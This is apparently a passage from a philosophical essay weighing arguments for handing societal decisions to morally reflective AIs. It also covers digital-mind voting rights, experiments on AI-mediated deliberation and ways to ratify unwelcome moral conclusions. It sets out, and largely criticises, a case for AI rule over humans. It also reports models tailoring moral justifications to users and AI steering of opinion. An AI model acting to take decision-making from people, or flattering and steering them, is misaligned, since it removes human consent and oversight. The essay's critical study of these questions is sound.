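Critics of handoff object that it would disenfranchise humanity even if the AI were benevolent. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* replies that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more beings. Most future minds may be digital, and if they can be harmed, liberal principles favour giving them political rights. They would soon outnumber humans and make nearly all the decisions, without anyone seizing power. According to Bentham's Bulldog, the only way to prevent this in a world full of digital minds would be to deny them the vote.

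He also appeals to Bostrom's suggestion that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If AI rulers were more likely than humans to take digital minds' interests seriously, billions of digital minds could expect to benefit for every human who lost political influence. He thinks that would be worth it, just as it would be worth disenfranchising one person to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent.

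A serious practical objection to giving digital minds the vote is that their makers could create enough of them to decide elections. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 US presidential election. A company that could run 160 million copies of one digital mind could outvote them all, and it could choose or train a mind that shared its political views. This would be true even if the copies were sincere, virtuous by most tests and entitled to protection.

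A constitution could limit the copying of digital minds, or let all copies of one mind share a single vote. It could also require separate majorities of humans and digital minds for major changes, as Swiss constitutional amendments need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Digital minds would then have real political power but could not overrule humans on major changes. Bentham's Bulldog is therefore wrong that people must either accept handoff or disenfranchise digital minds. Humans could also give digital minds legal protection without votes, as they do with children, but groups that had to rely on others' goodwill have often suffered badly.

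Another problem with the argument from numbers is that it would seem to justify taking away a person's vote by force, since the benefit to billions would be the same. Bentham's Bulldog describes peaceful routes to handoff, but the argument doesn't depend on the route being peaceful. Estlund's question applies here too, because being right about digital minds would not by itself give an AI the right to rule.

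### What an afternoon of argument can do

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that correct arguments would be enough to persuade people. They give the example of a Sumerian priest, who would be hard to convince in one afternoon that online privacy matters.

The priest may be very intelligent, and his temple's sealed storerooms may have given him some idea of keeping things from other people. But he would still have to learn what a computer is, why strangers would want records of everything he reads and buys, and why anyone should have a private life that rulers and gods may not inspect. He could perhaps learn this over several years of living among us, but not in an afternoon. An AI with four hours to explain a million years of reflection would have to cover more than two billion hours of thought in each hour.

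Some long investigations end in a short argument. The case for saving a distant child at the cost of a new suit takes a paragraph, and most people can follow it, but many who accept it still don't give the money. Hills reports the philosopher Robert Howell's related worry that someone who accepts a moral claim on trust may lack the feelings and motives that usually go with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an argument is more likely to work on people who already want to defer to their more reflective selves. They suspect that most people think the idea of reflecting on the good makes no sense, expect it not to change their views, or see their idealised selves as alien and unwelcome.

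Bentham's Bulldog adds that people have probably already corrected many of the moral errors that were easiest to give up. The errors left for AI to correct are therefore likely to be the ones people most want to keep.

There are also signs that people will listen to moral advice from AI. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated such advice as comparable to or better than that of professional ethicists, but also evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to what they infer about the user's identity. An AI that gave each person the justification they liked most could win wide agreement without improving anyone's understanding. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reviews research suggesting that reasons without emotional force often fail to change moral positions, although according to its title AI models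 can change them.

### Experiments on AI-assisted deliberation

The best-known experiment used the *Habermas Machine*, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. The members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
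2. One language model drafts a number of statements, for example 32, that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count selects the winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that, in rounds lasting about 15 minutes, the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and often moved towards a shared view. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56 per cent. Statements revised after criticism gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would justify.

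The machine looks for statements that a group will endorse, so a correct but unwelcome conclusion would probably lose the simulated election among the drafts. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine predicts people's rankings of the drafts instead of asking for all of them. That is harmless when people can reject the final statement, but if a government adopted a moral conclusion because a model predicted that people would approve of it, the government would not have their consent.

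Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used AI to prepare people for a discussion. They studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy such as police use of facial recognition, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, or watched an unrelated video. An AI then scored the discussion transcripts for qualities such as justification and respect, and about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed.

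Opinions changed about as much with the chatbot as without it. Between the start and end of the experiment, the average change on a seven-point scale was 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 after writing alone and 0.79 after the video. But 30 per cent of chatbot users had already changed their answer before the discussion, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot wasn't steering people. The result is less encouraging for advocates of fast reflection, because better discussion didn't produce faster moral change.

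Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested *losers' consent*, the acceptance of a decision that went against you. Their 181 participants voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and always saw the decision go against their vote. Some first explored a display of other participants' views, with recordings of them talking about their lives. The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations among participants whom an AI had not interviewed beforehand, but by only about 0.18 among those it had interviewed, perhaps because they felt more invested in the result. It had no clear effect on support for the policies.

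So people can come to trust a decision without agreeing with it, as they would need to do to ratify a conclusion they didn't welcome. But Fulay and colleagues had fixed every outcome in advance and displayed profiles chosen to match it, so participants had become more trusting of a vote that didn't determine anything. People's feeling that a process is legitimate is therefore poor evidence that it is, and a government could use the same techniques to make them accept a decision it had already made.

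*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a useful check on AI persuasion. It compares how people's views change after they talk to an AI with how they changed in Deliberative Polls, where citizens discuss an issue with one another and question experts. If an AI moves people in a very different direction from the polls, it may be steering them.

Simulating the public would be quicker than consulting it. *Agora* (2026) mentions work on AI "digital representatives" that would stand in for individuals in collective decisions. However, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups agreed more than the human groups had, and a simulated assembly on a moral question might do the same. Many people may not want AI involved at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, describe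 an "AI penalty" in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation run by AI and expected it to be worse.

### Five ways to ratify a conclusion

Ratification can be slow even when the question is narrow. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and the public helped remake the US rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. A fast reflection might produce thousands of conclusions at least as difficult as kidney allocation, so people would have to choose which deserved a full public process.

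| Procedure | Who has to agree | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | A majority of voters | A few basic questions with clear options | Most voters have little time to study the argument |
| Citizens' assembly | A random sample of citizens who study the question | Difficult arguments that take days to explain | The public may reject what the assembly accepts |
| Staged adoption with reversal | A legislature, at first for a limited time | Policies whose results appear within years | Some effects cannot be undone |
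| Veto by affected groups | Every group that would bear a serious burden | Protecting minorities | Groups that profit from an injustice can block reform |
| Adoption by individuals only | Each person, for their own conduct | Private choices, such as diet | It doesn't protect the victims of people who refuse |

A referendum gives a decision strong democratic backing, but only from those who can vote. In 1959 two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted rejected giving women the vote in national elections, and it took until 1971 for two-thirds to accept it. Women could not vote in either referendum, so the country adopted the correct conclusion only after enough men had changed their minds.

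Citizens' assemblies give people more time. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 randomly chosen citizens to study its electoral system for most of a year. They voted 146 to 7 for a new one. In the referendum that followed, 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, short of the required 60 per cent. Most voters hadn't gone through the assembly's reasoning, which is a mild version of the problem with the Sumerian priest. An assembly and the public can still agree. In 2017 about two-thirds of an Irish assembly favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban, though Ireland had been arguing about abortion for decades.

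Adopting a conclusion in stages lets people judge it by its results as well as by the arguments for it. Britain suspended the death penalty for murder for five years in 1965 and made the change permanent in 1969. Most of the public still supported hanging, but voters could remove members of Parliament, and a later Parliament could have brought hanging back. This seems the best general model for adopting an AI's conclusions, provided that the policy really can be reversed.

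Vetoes protect minorities, but they make correct proposals much harder to adopt. If ten groups each have a 90 per cent chance of accepting a correct proposal, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten accept it is only 35 per cent. Someone also has to decide which interests deserve a veto, since slaveholders would have counted as a group affected by abolition. Leaving adoption to individuals avoids these disputes and forces nobody to act on a belief they don't share. It would have let Quakers free their own slaves, but people whose owners rejected abolition would have remained enslaved.

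### An unwelcome verdict about population

Suppose the AI concludes that totalism is correct, and that humanity should therefore fill a newly reachable region of space with an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this implication the *repugnant conclusion*. The region can support either of two populations. A life with zero welfare is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

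| | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion |
| Population Z | 2 trillion | 1 | 2,000 billion |

Parfit's version of the main argument is short enough that a citizens' assembly could follow it in an afternoon. It starts with A and adds 10 billion people with a welfare of 40. Nobody is worse off, and the new people have lives worth living, so the change doesn't seem bad. The next step gives all 20 billion people a welfare of 75. Total and average welfare both rise, and everyone is equal, so this seems an improvement. Repeating these two steps eventually leads to Z.

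Many members would probably accept each move and still reject Z. Unlike the Sumerian priest, they would understand the argument but not believe its conclusion. The AI might tell them that it distrusted their reaction because nobody can picture two trillion lives. It could add that 29 philosophers and economists agreed in 2021 that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to rule out a theory. Some members might change their minds, but others could reasonably reply that they were less confident in any step of the argument than in their judgment that A was better.

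If the AI was right about Z and the assembly chose A, half of the possible value would be lost. Bentham's Bulldog would see this as a strong reason not to leave the choice to humans. On Estlund's view, being right would not by itself give the AI authority to impose Z. The assembly might also propose a moral trade that kept nearby regions for populations like A and left distant ones to supporters of Z, but this would satisfy only people who didn't mind Z existing far away.

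With staged adoption, the government would begin with a settlement of one million people at a welfare of 1 and review it after 30 years. This test would be valuable because Z leaves little room for error. If the planners had overestimated everyone's welfare by 2 units, each person would have a welfare of −1, and the full population's total welfare would be −2,000 billion. The settlers could say whether they were glad to be alive, which would help detect that mistake. But their answers wouldn't show that Z was better than A, since people in A would be glad to be alive too.

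Reversing the policy would be much harder than bringing back the death penalty. The government could stop creating people or spend more on the settlers, but it couldn't undo their existence. If the settlers had votes and the programme reached its full size, the original 10 billion people would be 0.5 per cent of the electorate. The settlers might vote to continue the programme or, more probably, to have fewer children and better lives. Any review meant to leave the decision with the original population would have to happen while the settlement was still small.
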